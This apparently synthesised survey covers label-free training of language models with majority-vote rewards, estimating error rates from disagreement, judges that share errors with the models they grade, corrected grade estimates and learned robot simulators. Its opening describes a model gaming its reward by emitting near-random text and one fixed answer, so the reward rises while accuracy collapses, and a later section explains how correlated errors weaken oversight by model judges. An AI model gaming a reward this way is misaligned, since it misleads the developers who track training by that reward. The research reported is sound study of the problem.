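The reward jumped as accuracy collapsed. By then the model was writing what looked like random text, followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. A developer watching only the reward would have thought training was going well.

The same method did not collapse on the 30 AIME problems. The model soon gave the same answer to a given problem every time. Once all the samples agree, every reward equals the average, so the update is zero. With thousands of new problems, some disagreement always remains, and the model can easily remove it by ignoring the question.

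Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was to stop training at peak performance, which they could find using true labels for 1% of DAPO, or about 170 problems. The second was to use the original model to generate all the labels and keep them fixed. Because these labels differ between questions, giving the same answer to every question no longer earns the full reward. The third was to train only on the third of the problems where the original model agreed with itself most, which prevented collapse over three passes through the data. The second and third remedies require no true labels, but neither corrects a majority answer that was wrong from the start.

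Other self-generated rewards have the same weakness. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared rewards for agreement with rewards for confidence in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*. Performance rose and then fell with all of them, and the timing of the fall depended mainly on what the model had learned before this training, not on the training settings.

Whether majority rewards help also depends on the subject. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested them on Qwen and Llama models. Only a maths-specialised Qwen model made lasting gains, on maths and science. A general Qwen model with 3 billion parameters improved on science for a while but collapsed after 500 updates. Llama 3.2 3B did not improve on maths. Its base version did learn from majority rewards after the researchers trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical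 text and then on worked solutions with full reasoning.

Zuo and colleagues had reported gains for Llama models, including a rise from 43.9% to 61.6% on MATH-500 for the 3B model. But they trained and tested each model on the same questions, while Rahman and colleagues tested on questions not used in training. A model can become more consistent on the questions it practises without getting better at others.

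### When a wrong answer is in the lead

When a model's most common answer to a question is wrong, the vote will usually pick it. Training then makes that answer more common, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin. Eventually the right answer hardly ever appears. This is the same confirmation bias that occurs in pseudo-labelling, with the model updating the labels during training.

Wrong majorities are much more common on hard questions. In the tests by Wilson and colleagues, the majority answer of Qwen3-4B-Base was wrong on 66 of the 134 MATH-500 problems at the hardest level (49%), compared with about one in six at the other levels and about 25% overall. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, also found that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with difficulty.

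Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual problems through training. They counted a problem as learned if the model went from failing to solving it, and as degraded if its accuracy on the problem dropped. On MATH-500, they found:

| Model | Learned | Degraded | Single-answer accuracy before | After |
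|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.2% | 53.8% | 43.9% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.6% | 13.8% | 77.2% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.4% | 0.8% | 52.9% | 89.1% |

Llama's average accuracy rose even though it got worse on more than half the problems. This can happen because accuracy moves towards 100% on problems where the majority answer is correct, and these gains outweigh the losses elsewhere. A developer with an answer key who looked only at the average would miss these losses.

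On the problems that Llama ended up getting wrong, the right answer won about 58% of the votes early in training and almost none in the final third. Lin and colleagues found that such problems rarely recovered. They propose watching the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one update to the next, because it falls before accuracy does. A developer can measure it without labels, but it also falls when the model settles on right answers, so a drop doesn't show whether the majority answer is right.

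### A race between two answers

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, derived a law for which answer a question will settle on. They studied multiple-choice questions with two answers close together at the start. Early votes depend on which few answers the model happens to sample. Once one answer has a clear lead, the reward widens it, so luck matters mainly at the beginning. In the simplest case, where training adjusts each answer separately, the law for small steps is

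P(runner-up wins) = P(Z > gap/(σ√η)).

Here Z is a standard normal random variable, and the gap is the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' starting probabilities. The step size η measures how far one update moves the gap. σ measures the noise in the votes and can be calculated from the starting probabilities and the number of samples. The square root appears because smaller steps allow more votes before one answer wins, so the noise averages out more.

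In a simulated question with ten options and eight samples per vote, the answer that started in second place won 30% of the time. With a step a quarter as large, the formula gives about 15%. Smaller steps therefore make the answer that starts in first place more likely to win, which is good only if that answer is right.

A real network can't adjust each answer separately, because the answers share parameters. As training pushes down the losing options, it also pulls down whichever of the top two answers is more closely tied to them. This shifts the gap between the top two and can make the runner-up the likely winner. Hwang and colleagues measured these ties before training and used them to predict the winners for three models on questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Their predictions were better than those of a standard statistical model fitted to the results afterwards, even when up to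 64 questions shared the same parameters.

A race counted as decided when one answer reached a probability of 95%. In the sets where training continued for 300 updates, none of the 1,792 decided questions later changed its answer. This is strong evidence of lock-in, at least for short answers and repeated training on the same questions. The law doesn't use the correct answers, so it predicts a wrong winner as readily as a right one. It may be useful for finding close races, where a correct label supplied early could change the result.

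### Sharpening what the model already prefers

He and colleagues argue that all rewards based on a model's own agreement or confidence do the same thing: they sharpen its initial preferences. A standard result in reinforcement learning shows what this means for one question. Suppose the majority label stays fixed and training penalises departures from the starting model with weight β. The best possible model under this objective has

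new odds of the majority answer = old odds × e^(1/β),

and all the other answers shrink in proportion. With β = 1/3, the factor is about 20. An answer that the model gave 40% of the time rises to 93%. If that answer is right, accuracy rises from 40% to 93%. If it is wrong and the right answer started at 30%, accuracy falls to 3.5%.

A completely sharpened model always gives the answer that was its majority answer before training, so it is as accurate as majority voting with the original model, which requires no further training. Huang and colleagues obtained the same kind of gain by picking a model's most probable answer from 50 samples, but training makes the gain permanent.

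But in the first TTRL results, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's single-answer accuracy on MATH-500 after training was 83.4%, above its majority accuracy of 66.4% before training. Sharpening the model's answers to each question separately cannot produce that gain, because it never turns a wrong majority answer into a right one. What the model learned on some questions must have helped it with others.

### Why wrong labels can cancel

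Wilson and colleagues explain this by looking at the whole update instead of single questions. For each question, the training program computes a gradient, the direction in which to change the model's parameters to increase the reward on that question. It adds up the gradients for a batch of questions and applies the sum to the parameters, which all questions share. With batches of 64 to 128, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own question, and the outcome depends on how the errors from many wrong labels add up.

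If correct labels tend to push the model in the same direction, for example towards more careful algebra, while wrong labels push it in unrelated directions, the correct part of the update grows much faster than the error as the batch gets larger. A hundred equal pushes in the same direction add up to a hundred pushes' worth of movement, but in unrelated directions they add up to only about ten, because most of them cancel.

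To make this exact, let R be the size of the misdirected part of the update, meaning the part at right angles to the update from true labels, divided by the size of that true-label update. Then

R² = ε × (s_e²/s_g²) × [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g].

B is the number of questions in the batch, and ε is the share of them whose majority answer is wrong. s_e is the typical size of one question's misdirected error, and s_g is that of its true-label gradient. The coherence ρ_e is the average alignment between the errors of different questions, from 0 if they point in unrelated directions to 1 if they all point the same way. ρ_g is the same quantity for the true-label gradients.

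In words, the misdirection depends on how many labels are wrong, how large their errors are, and whether the errors add up faster or slower than the true signal. If ρ_e is zero, R shrinks towards zero as the batch grows, however many labels are wrong. If ρ_e is positive, R never falls below a floor of

ε × (s_e/s_g) × √(ρ_e/ρ_g).

The table shows R when 30% of majorities are wrong, errors and true gradients are equally large, and ρ_g is 0.02:

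| Questions in the batch | Errors unrelated (ρ_e = 0) | Errors as coherent as the true signal (ρ_e = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| no limit | 0 | 0.30 |

Unrelated errors and shared errors look almost the same in a small batch, but a large batch averages out nearly all of the unrelated ones and leaves the shared ones. Random and shared errors in repeated answers differ in the same way, but here the errors are compared across questions. If a model makes the same mistake in all 64 answers to one question, that error is shared within the question but can still cancel against different mistakes on other questions in the update.

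Independent flips are a simple special case. Suppose each true reward r, which is 0 or 1, has a probability ε of being switched. Its average value becomes

(1 − ε)r + ε(1 − r) = ε + (1 − 2ε)r.

Subtracting the average reward for the question removes the constant ε and leaves the true update multiplied by 1 − 2ε. With 30% of rewards switched (ε = 0.3), the expected update points in the same direction but is 40% as large, and with 50% switched it is zero.

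### Measuring the errors on five models

Wilson and colleagues used five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to test whether the errors of majority voting are unrelated. They compared updates by their cosine, which is 1 if two updates point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Two true-label updates differ if they come from different questions, and their cosines ranged from 0.37 to 0.84. The cosines between majority-vote and true-label updates were about as high. After correcting for the choice of questions, they found that the cosine between the expected majority-vote and true-label updates was 1 within the margin of error for all five models.

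In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the model's majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. The combined update still made right answers more likely on 82% of these questions, because the effect of the other questions outweighed that of the wrong labels.

The most convincing evidence is a control on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The researchers took true rewards and switched some of them, either at random or by a rule that applied to every question: switch the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones. The table gives the corrected cosine with the true update. (Noise in the estimates can push it slightly above 1.)

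| Share of rewards switched | At random | By the common rule |
|---|---|---|
| about 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| about 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| about 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

At 30%, the random errors left the update's direction intact, while the common rule pushed the model slightly away from the right answers. The number of wrong rewards was about the same in both cases, so a developer who knew only the error rate could not have told which update would help.

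The cosine leaves out the questions where it matters most, those where all 16 of the model's answers are wrong. True labels give no update on these questions, so no comparison is possible. A majority vote still gives an update unless the answers are unanimous, and that update can only favour a wrong answer. The cosine covers only questions with both right and wrong answers, which were 164 of the 256 for Qwen3-4B-Base.

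Wilson and colleagues also stress that the equivalence is local. It applies to the two updates for the same model at one moment, and small differences can build up. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 updates with each kind of label and tested it on MATH-500, which had almost no overlap with the training problems. Majority accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority labels and to 84.5% with true labels. Doubling the batch didn't close a similar gap at update 10, so the formula for a single update leaves something out. Over nine updates, the errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would have, which might explain part of the gap, but nine updates are too few to tell.

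### Where the two accounts meet

The results of that experiment mostly, but not entirely, support the sharpening account. Single-answer accuracy rose by 23.7 percentage points with majority labels, almost as much as the 26.2 points with true labels. Majority accuracy over 64 samples rose by only 2.6 points with majority labels, compared with 9.9 with true labels. So majority rewards mainly made the model more likely to give, in a single attempt, an answer that its majority vote would already have found.

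However, 13 of the 66 hardest-level problems that started with a wrong majority answer had a right one after 20 updates, about three times as many as would change through resampling alone. The model had not trained on these problems, so the improvement must have come from training on others. He et al. describe self-reward as amplifying existing preferences rather than discovering new knowledge. This may be true of the model as a whole, since it could already do the necessary algebra in some contexts, but it is too strong as a claim about each question.

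The two accounts also describe different kinds of training. Wilson and colleagues made 20 updates using a pool of about 29,000 problems, so training had little chance to reinforce the same mistakes repeatedly. Zuo and colleagues went through MATH-500 ten times and AIME 2024 eighty times. When the majority answer to a question is wrong, each repetition pushes the model further towards it, and these effects don't cancel out. Wilson and colleagues expect majority labels to fail under such repetition, and when many questions share a misconception. That fits the degraded problems and the lock-in found in the other studies.

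A good first update does not guarantee that training will succeed. Llama 3.2 3B showed no measurable misdirection at the start of training, yet Rahman and colleagues found that it did not improve from majority rewards. When they replaced true labels with each model's own most common wrong answer, Qwen models kept their gains on maths and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong, while Llama got worse at 50%. Llama also learned less than Qwen from true labels, so part of the problem may be that it learns less from any reward.

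### Repairing the vote

Several methods give less weight to doubtful majorities. *RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that majority answers are much less accurate when few samples agree on them. Its method spreads the reward over several candidate answers, gives little weight to questions on which the original model was inconsistent, and penalises every answer when the largest group is very small. With Qwen3-4B-Base, this raised average accuracy on six benchmarks to 51.0%, compared with 42.2% for TTRL and 51.4% for true labels. The near-tie with true labels depends on one benchmark of science and maths questions, where the method scored 80.9% and true labels 73.7%. On the other five benchmarks, the method averaged 44.9%, compared with 46.9% for true labels and 38.7% for TTRL.

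Lin and colleagues reduce the reward on problems whose majority answer keeps changing, give a small reward to minority answers with at least a quarter of the votes, and often skip problems that were contested and then settled. These changes cut the share of degraded problems for Llama from 60.2% to 28.0%. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding only strong majorities and using negative labels to rule out some answers.

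Because these repairs use disagreement among samples as a warning sign, they can stop a weak lead from becoming a false consensus, but they still give full weight to a wrong answer that nearly every sample repeats. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a majority can reflect a systematic bias, in which case the information needed to correct it has to come from the minority or from outside.

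Liao and colleagues use an outside tool. A language model turns each sampled solution into a short Python program and runs it. If the program's result matches the solution's answer, the sample passes and its answer gets extra votes. Suppose six of ten samples give a wrong answer and none passes, while four give the right answer and two of those pass. If a passing sample counts as five votes, the right answer wins 12 to 6.

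For a Qwen maths model with 1.5 billion parameters, this raised accuracy from TTRL's 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024, and from 73.0% to 74.6% on MATH-500. On MATH-500, the relative gain over TTRL grew from 0.2% at the easiest level to 4.3% at the hardest, where wrong majorities are most common.

Python does the arithmetic independently of the model, so it can expose a calculation error even if most samples share it. But the program follows the reasoning in the solution it is checking, so it can repeat a misreading of the problem and give a wrong answer extra votes. The tests a model writes for its own code can repeat a misreading in the same way.

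## Estimating an error rate with few or no true labels

A program can check arithmetic, but a person has to check most other answers, which is slow and expensive. A developer who can't afford that may still want to know what share of a model's answers are wrong. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers on the same photographs, with the same architecture but different random starting weights or a different order of training examples. They then measured how often the two classifiers disagreed about new photographs, which requires no labels. On three standard sets of small images, the disagreement rate was close to the error rate.

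Two classifiers' disagreement rate doesn't have to match their error rate. If each is wrong on 10% of the photographs, they could disagree on none of them (if they make the same mistakes) or on 20% (if they never go wrong on the same photograph). Nakkiran and Bansal had found the match in 2020 for classifiers trained on separate sets of photographs. Classifiers trained on the same set disagreed only slightly less, though one might expect a much larger drop. Their error rate was typically between 1 and 1.3 times their disagreement rate, so disagreement slightly underestimated error. The estimate was still within about 30% for classifiers trained on only 2,000 photographs, whose error rates reached 50% to 60%.

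### Why disagreement can match the error rate

Suppose someone trains a very large number of copies with different random seeds. For a given photograph, let pₖ be the share of copies that answer k, and let qₖ be the probability that k is the true label. Then

chance that two random copies agree = Σ pₖ × pₖ

chance that a random copy is right = Σ pₖ × qₖ.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the copies are calibrated as a group, so that, for example, answers given by 20% of the copies are right 20% of the time. Among answers with the same p, the average q then equals p, so the two sums have the same average over many photographs. The agreement rate therefore equals the accuracy, which means the disagreement rate equals the error rate.

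For example, suppose the copies split 80 to 20 between two answers on every photograph. Two random copies agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, so they disagree 32% of the time. The error rate depends on how often the majority is right:

| Majority answer is right | Disagreement rate | Error rate of a random copy |
|---|---|---|
| always | 32% | 20% |
| 80% of the time | 32% | 32% |
| never | 32% | 80% |

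The disagreement rate and the error rate match only in the middle row, where the copies are calibrated. This also explains the earlier example of two models that had the same disagreement rate, although one made twice as many errors. Only the more accurate one was calibrated, so only its disagreement rate matched its error rate.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. The disagreement rate is the error rate that the copies' own probabilities imply, and the same theorem holds for any single model that outputs probabilities. To verify the estimate on new data, a developer has to check that the copies are calibrated on those data, which takes labels. Kirsch and Gal also found that calibration gets worse as the copies disagree more, even on data like those used in training, so the estimate is least reliable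 when it is high. Jiang and colleagues added the point about circularity to the final version of their paper.

The paper's own experiments tested classifiers on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object, after training them on only one of these styles. For classifiers that had first learned from a large general set of photographs, disagreement roughly matched error for most pairs of training and test styles. It did not match when classifiers trained on photographs were tested on cartoons or sketches, or when those trained on sketches were tested on photographs. Someone with only unlabelled cartoons could not have told whether disagreement matched error on them. The method still seems useful for comparing similar classifiers on familiar data, where calibration has already been checked.

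### Errors that different models share

Language models have the same problem. Semantic entropy misses any mistake that a model repeats in every sample. A second model could expose such mistakes, but only if it makes different ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compares the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If they had chosen at random among the wrong options, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although no public information links the two.

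Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that they are right when they tend to make the same errors. Suppose two models each get 80% of a set of four-option questions right. In the first row below, their errors are independent, so both are wrong on 4% of the questions. In the second, they tend to fail on the same questions, so both are wrong on 12% of the questions. When both are wrong in this second case, they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time.

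| | Both right | Same wrong answer | Share of agreed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 64% | 1.3% | 98% |
| Shared errors | 72% | 7.2% | 91% |

In the second row, an agreed answer is more than four times as likely to be wrong. The models also agree more often, on 79% of questions instead of 65%, so someone without an answer key would probably trust them more. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* found that for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but their majority vote was right far less often.

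Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity as the agreement between two models beyond what their accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The similarity score is 0 for the first pair in the table and 0.4 for the second. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models give to each option. Among 130 models, similarity rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers. Harder questions explained little of this trend.

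Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge free-text answers without an answer key. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of a large Llama model's. But on multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the small Qwen model 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves, even after accounting for accuracy, so a judge from another developer can still be biased.

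A judge can even reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose it answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly, and its answers are used as the key. Model A gets the same 80 right and 10 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. Model A agrees with the judge on 90 questions, because they share 10 mistakes, while B agrees with it on only 85. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that this reversal always happens on yes/no questions when every model is right wherever the judge is. Real models don't fit that condition exactly, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports the same tendency, with judges overrating models weaker than themselves and underrating stronger ones.

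### Proving some errors by contradiction

Researchers can prove that two models share some errors without using any labels. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had models separately judge the two claims in pairs of opposites, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so if two models both accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is false.

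Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those pairs they both accept the true one as well. The contradictions prove 6 of the 10 shared errors. In the other 4, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, which looks like a correct pair of answers. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no method that uses only the models' verdicts can guarantee a higher minimum for shared errors. They tested 15 open models on five datasets and corrected for the models' tendency to say yes. Up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the contradictions alone proved that at least 11% were.

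They also show why a more independent partner may not help much. If two models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Two models with error rates of 20% each will both be wrong on 4% of claims if their errors are independent, and on 8% if the correlation is 0.25. Lowering the correlation helps, but a less accurate partner can cancel the benefit. In one set of tests, Gorbett and colleagues used classifiers applied to the models' internal activations. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, the correlation also fell, but that share rose slightly. Adding more models also has limited benefit. Gorbett and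 colleagues cite a 2026 result by Kohli that a panel of nine leading models, used as judges, gave only about as much information as two independent votes.

### Test sets made by a generator

A developer with no labelled data to spare could also generate a test set. Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) tried this in *On Predicting Generalization using GANs* with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They trained a GAN on the same labelled photographs as the classifiers, used it to generate new images of each class, and measured the classifiers' accuracy on these. Without any adjustment, this figure predicted accuracy on real test photographs well, accounting for about 80% of the variation between classifiers on CIFAR-10 and 92% on Tiny ImageNet, a harder set.

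Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on tasks from a 2020 competition to predict how much worse classifiers would do on new data than on their training data. The method scored higher than the top three teams on four of six tasks. They left out two other tasks, on flowers and pets, because the training sets were small and the classes uneven, which made a GAN hard to train. Data on rare diseases would probably cause the same difficulty.

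Many of the classifiers had nearly memorised the training photographs, so their accuracy on those photographs was a poor guide to their accuracy on others. The GAN's images could expose this memorisation because they were new to the classifiers. The GAN's success therefore need not conflict with the data processing inequality, even though all its information about the world came from the same training photographs. In the features that well-trained classifiers compute, the GAN's images were closer to the real test photographs than to the training ones. Zhang and colleagues know of no theory that fully explains this, and GANs often leave out much of the variety in real images.

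The method depends on the test photographs coming from the same source as the training ones. It also can't reveal an error that the GAN and the classifier both learned from their shared data. If a hospital labeled every training scan from one unusual scanner "healthy", the GAN would generate similar scans labeled "healthy", and the classifier would seem to do well on them.

Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, combine generated data with a few real labels. They divide the possible examples into regions, each around one real labelled example, and compare the model's errors on real and generated examples within each region. With unlimited data, their bound is

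true error rate ≥ error rate on generated data − average difference within regions.

This method can show that a model's error rate is at least 5%, for example, but not that it is at most 5%, which a hospital would usually rather know. The version for limited data also assumes that generated examples fall into each region about as often as real ones do, because the real proportions are unknown. If the generator rarely produces scans from the unusual scanner, the method will count them as rare in reality too.

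In a simulation with a true error rate of about 7.1%, the bound was 5.6% with a perfect generator and fell to 3.5% as the researchers made the generator worse. The method looked better on real data. For one classifier that predicted whether bank customers would open a deposit, the true error rate was 10.2%, the bound was 9.6%, and the error rate on unselected generated data was 21.5%. However, Hoang Thanh and colleagues had tuned the generator on the large labelled dataset from which they calculated the true error rate. Someone with only the 500 labels in the small test set could not have done this, so these results probably overstate how well the method would work for them.

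### Correcting a model's grades

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a few true labels to measure how wrong a model's grades are. Suppose a model grades 10,000 chatbot answers and marks 90% of them right. People then check 200 other answers, chosen at random from the same source. The model marks 91% of these right, but people mark only 83% right, so the model's grades are 8 points too high. The corrected estimate is

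90% + (83% − 91%) = 82%.

The correction works because the model's average grade is added once and subtracted once. Over many random samples, the two cancel and leave the average human grade. This holds whether the model's errors are random or shared with the chatbot, because the human grades don't depend on the model.

The precision of the estimate does depend on the model. Suppose its grades on the 200 answers were too generous on 9% and too harsh on 1%. The human grade minus the model's grade is then −1 on 9% of answers, +1 on 1%, and 0 on the rest. Its variance is 0.10 − 0.08² = 0.0936, so

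(standard error)² = 0.0936/200 + (0.9 × 0.1)/10,000 = 0.00048,

which gives a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. The human grades alone would give an estimate of 83%, with a standard error of √(0.83 × 0.17/200), or about 2.7 points. The correction is therefore worth about as much as another 100 human grades.

The uncorrected figure of 90% has a standard error of only 0.3 points, but it is probably about 8 points too high. More model grades would shrink the standard error without reducing this bias, as with the bootstrap for the clinic with one monitor. They would also do little for the corrected estimate, because nearly all of its uncertainty comes from the 200 human grades. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) finds a similar limit for benchmarks scored by language models, where disagreement between the judges adds an error that more test questions cannot reduce.

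A developer could instead estimate separately how the model grades right and wrong answers. Of the 200 answers, people marked 166 right and 34 wrong. The model accepted 164 of the right ones (98.8%) and 18 of the wrong ones (52.9%). If θ is the chatbot's true accuracy, the model should mark right

98.8% × θ + 52.9% × (1 − θ)

of all answers. Setting this equal to 90% gives θ = 81%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that a correction of this kind can be more precise than human grades alone, especially when the true accuracy is near 50% and the judge is good.

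Both corrections need the checked answers to be representative. If people checked only the answers with low confidence scores, they would learn little about the mistakes the model makes confidently. The tests in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) revealed 5% to 40% of the human labels uniformly at random, but a company that checks complaints first would not have a random sample. Human labels can also be wrong. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compares prediction-powered inference with a rival correction on four sets of short texts. On average, both gave better estimates than a small number of expert labels alone, but the comparison assumes the expert labels are correct.

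A correction for one chatbot may not suit another. If the judge overrates one by 8 points and the other by 3, using the same correction for both adds a 5-point error to the comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this makes comparisons between chatbots more fragile than estimates for a single chatbot. Checking a sample of answers from each is safer.

### How many labels a judge can save

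Prediction-powered inference can do worse than human grades alone if the model's grades are poor. A refinement avoids this by giving the model's grades less weight when they track the human ones badly. In the example, the best weight is about 0.77, which reduces the standard error to 2.1 points and makes the 200 human grades worth about 310. With unlimited model grades and the best weight, each human grade is worth

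1/(1 − r²)

grades, where r is the correlation between human and model grades.

Dorner and colleagues prove that this value is at most 2 if the judge is no more accurate at the task than the model it judges. However many grades such a judge produces, it can save at most half the human labels. The proof covers every correction that gives the right answer on average, so a cleverer one can't get around it. (A slightly weaker version of the limit applies if the judge gives probabilities instead of right-or-wrong verdicts.)

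To see where the limit comes from, suppose a model and its judge each get 90 of 100 yes/no questions right, and the judge marks the model right whenever their answers match. The table shows how the value of a human label depends on how many mistakes they share:

| Questions both get wrong | Model's accuracy according to the judge | Value of one human label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1.8 |
| 5 | 90% | 1.25 |
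| 10 | 100% | 1 |

In the first row, the judge marks 20 answers wrong, but half of them are correct. If the model and the judge were each right on 99 questions instead of 90 and still shared no mistakes, a label would be worth 1.98, which is close to the limit. In the second row, the judge's accuracy estimate is exactly right only because the five answers it wrongly accepts cancel out the five it wrongly rejects. Its individual verdicts are so unreliable that they save only a fifth of the labels. In the last row, the judge approves every answer and saves no labels.

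In experiments on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and MT-Bench, which tests chat responses, Dorner and colleagues found that using a model as a judge rarely cut the number of true labels needed by more than half. Larger reductions occurred only when the strongest models of 2024 judged much weaker ones. This limit matters most for a newly released model, which is likely to be better than any available judge in some respects. A developer who uses a much better model to monitor a small, cheap one can hope for a larger reduction.

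A judge can agree with people often and still be biased. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge that agrees with the true grades 85% of the time could still overrate or underrate a model by 15 points. To guarantee the right order for two models whose true scores differ by 2 points, the judge would have to agree with the true grades more than 99% of the time on each model, unless something else is known about its errors.

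### Pseudo-labels that are wrong in a predictable way

The estimates so far are single numbers, such as a chatbot's accuracy. Su, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Regression via Calibration*, use a few true labels and many biased pseudo-labels to predict an outcome for each new case. Their method has two steps:

1. On the labelled data, learn how the true outcome depends on both the inputs and the pseudo-label.
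2. Use this relationship to correct the pseudo-labels on the unlabelled data, then train a model on the corrected pseudo-labels, with or without the true labels, to predict the outcome from the inputs alone.

A badly wrong pseudo-label can still help if the first step can learn how it is wrong. For example, if the sign is always wrong, the first step learns to reverse it. Su and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 1,000 labelled and 10,000 pseudo-labelled cases, where the pseudo-label captured one part of the outcome. In one setting, the method removed about 42% of the avoidable error that remained after training on true labels alone. Reversing the sign of every pseudo-label did not change this figure. Training a model on the same pseudo-labels without correcting them increased the avoidable error by 81% with the original signs and 125% with the reversed ones.

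The method provably can beat any method without the extra pseudo-labels, even one that has the same true labels and all the unlabelled inputs. The main condition is that the correction is easier to learn than the outcome. The pseudo-label also has to carry information about the outcome that the inputs don't. A doctor's quick guess after seeing a patient might add such information, but a model's prediction from the same inputs does not, in the strict sense of the theory.

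Such a prediction may still help when labels are scarce. Su and colleagues used it to estimate how many homeless people lived in each census tract of Los Angeles County, with counts from 265 surveyed tracts and pseudo-labels for 1,545 others. The pseudo-labels came from general-purpose models for tabular data, which received the counts from the training tracts and the same seven facts about each tract as the final model. Across 24 versions of these models, the method reduced the typical prediction error by about 4% to 6% compared with using the surveyed tracts alone, probably because the general-purpose models had learned something useful from other tables. The gain is small, and the researchers measured it on only 53 tracts.

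The theory requires the labelled and unlabelled cases to come from the same population, and the pseudo-labels to be independent from one case to the next. The pseudo-labels in Los Angeles were not independent, because the general-purpose models made all their predictions from overlapping sets of surveyed tracts. If a correction learned in Los Angeles were used in another city, the labelled and unlabelled cases might also come from different populations, and measuring the difference would require new counts from that city.

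## Testing robots in a learned simulation

Trials on a real robot are slow to collect too, because someone has to put the objects back after every attempt. Developers would like to test a robot's policy, the program that turns camera images and an instruction into movements, without using the robot. One way is to run the policy in a world model, a learned model that predicts what the cameras will show after an action. Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, describe a closed-loop test, which works like this:

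1. Start from a real image of the scene.
2. Have the policy choose an action based on the current image.
3. Have the world model generate the images that would follow.
4. Give these images to the policy as its next input, and repeat until time runs out.
5. Have a person or another model judge from the video whether the robot completed the task.

One such sequence of actions and images is called a rollout. In this test, one learned model supplies the world in which developers assess another, so a wrong result can come from either. (A later section covers language models that simulate the tools another language model uses.)

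### Compounding errors and exploited ones

*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces world models back to model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to predict the effects of its actions and compares possible futures before acting. Researchers in that field ran into two problems that also affect robot tests.

The first is that errors compound, because each generated image becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose every round has a 1% chance of an error that changes the outcome of the task, and these errors are never corrected. After 25 rounds, 78% of rollouts would still be sound, but after 80 rounds only 45% would be. Both lengths are realistic. *ProWorld* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports about 25 rounds for tasks on the team's own robot and more than 80 for most tasks on a harder public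 benchmark.

*Persistent Robot World Models* (Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues, 2026) explains why the errors grow. Developers usually train a world model to continue real video, but in a rollout it has to continue its own flawed images. Within seconds, a bowl can turn into a shapeless blob. More real video does not help, because it contains no such flawed images. Bardhan and colleagues instead trained the model on its own output, using real video to judge which output was better. They had the model generate up to nine clips in a row and then 16 alternative continuations, and trained it towards the continuations closest to real video of the same actions. The retrained model beat the baseline in about 98% of paired comparisons.

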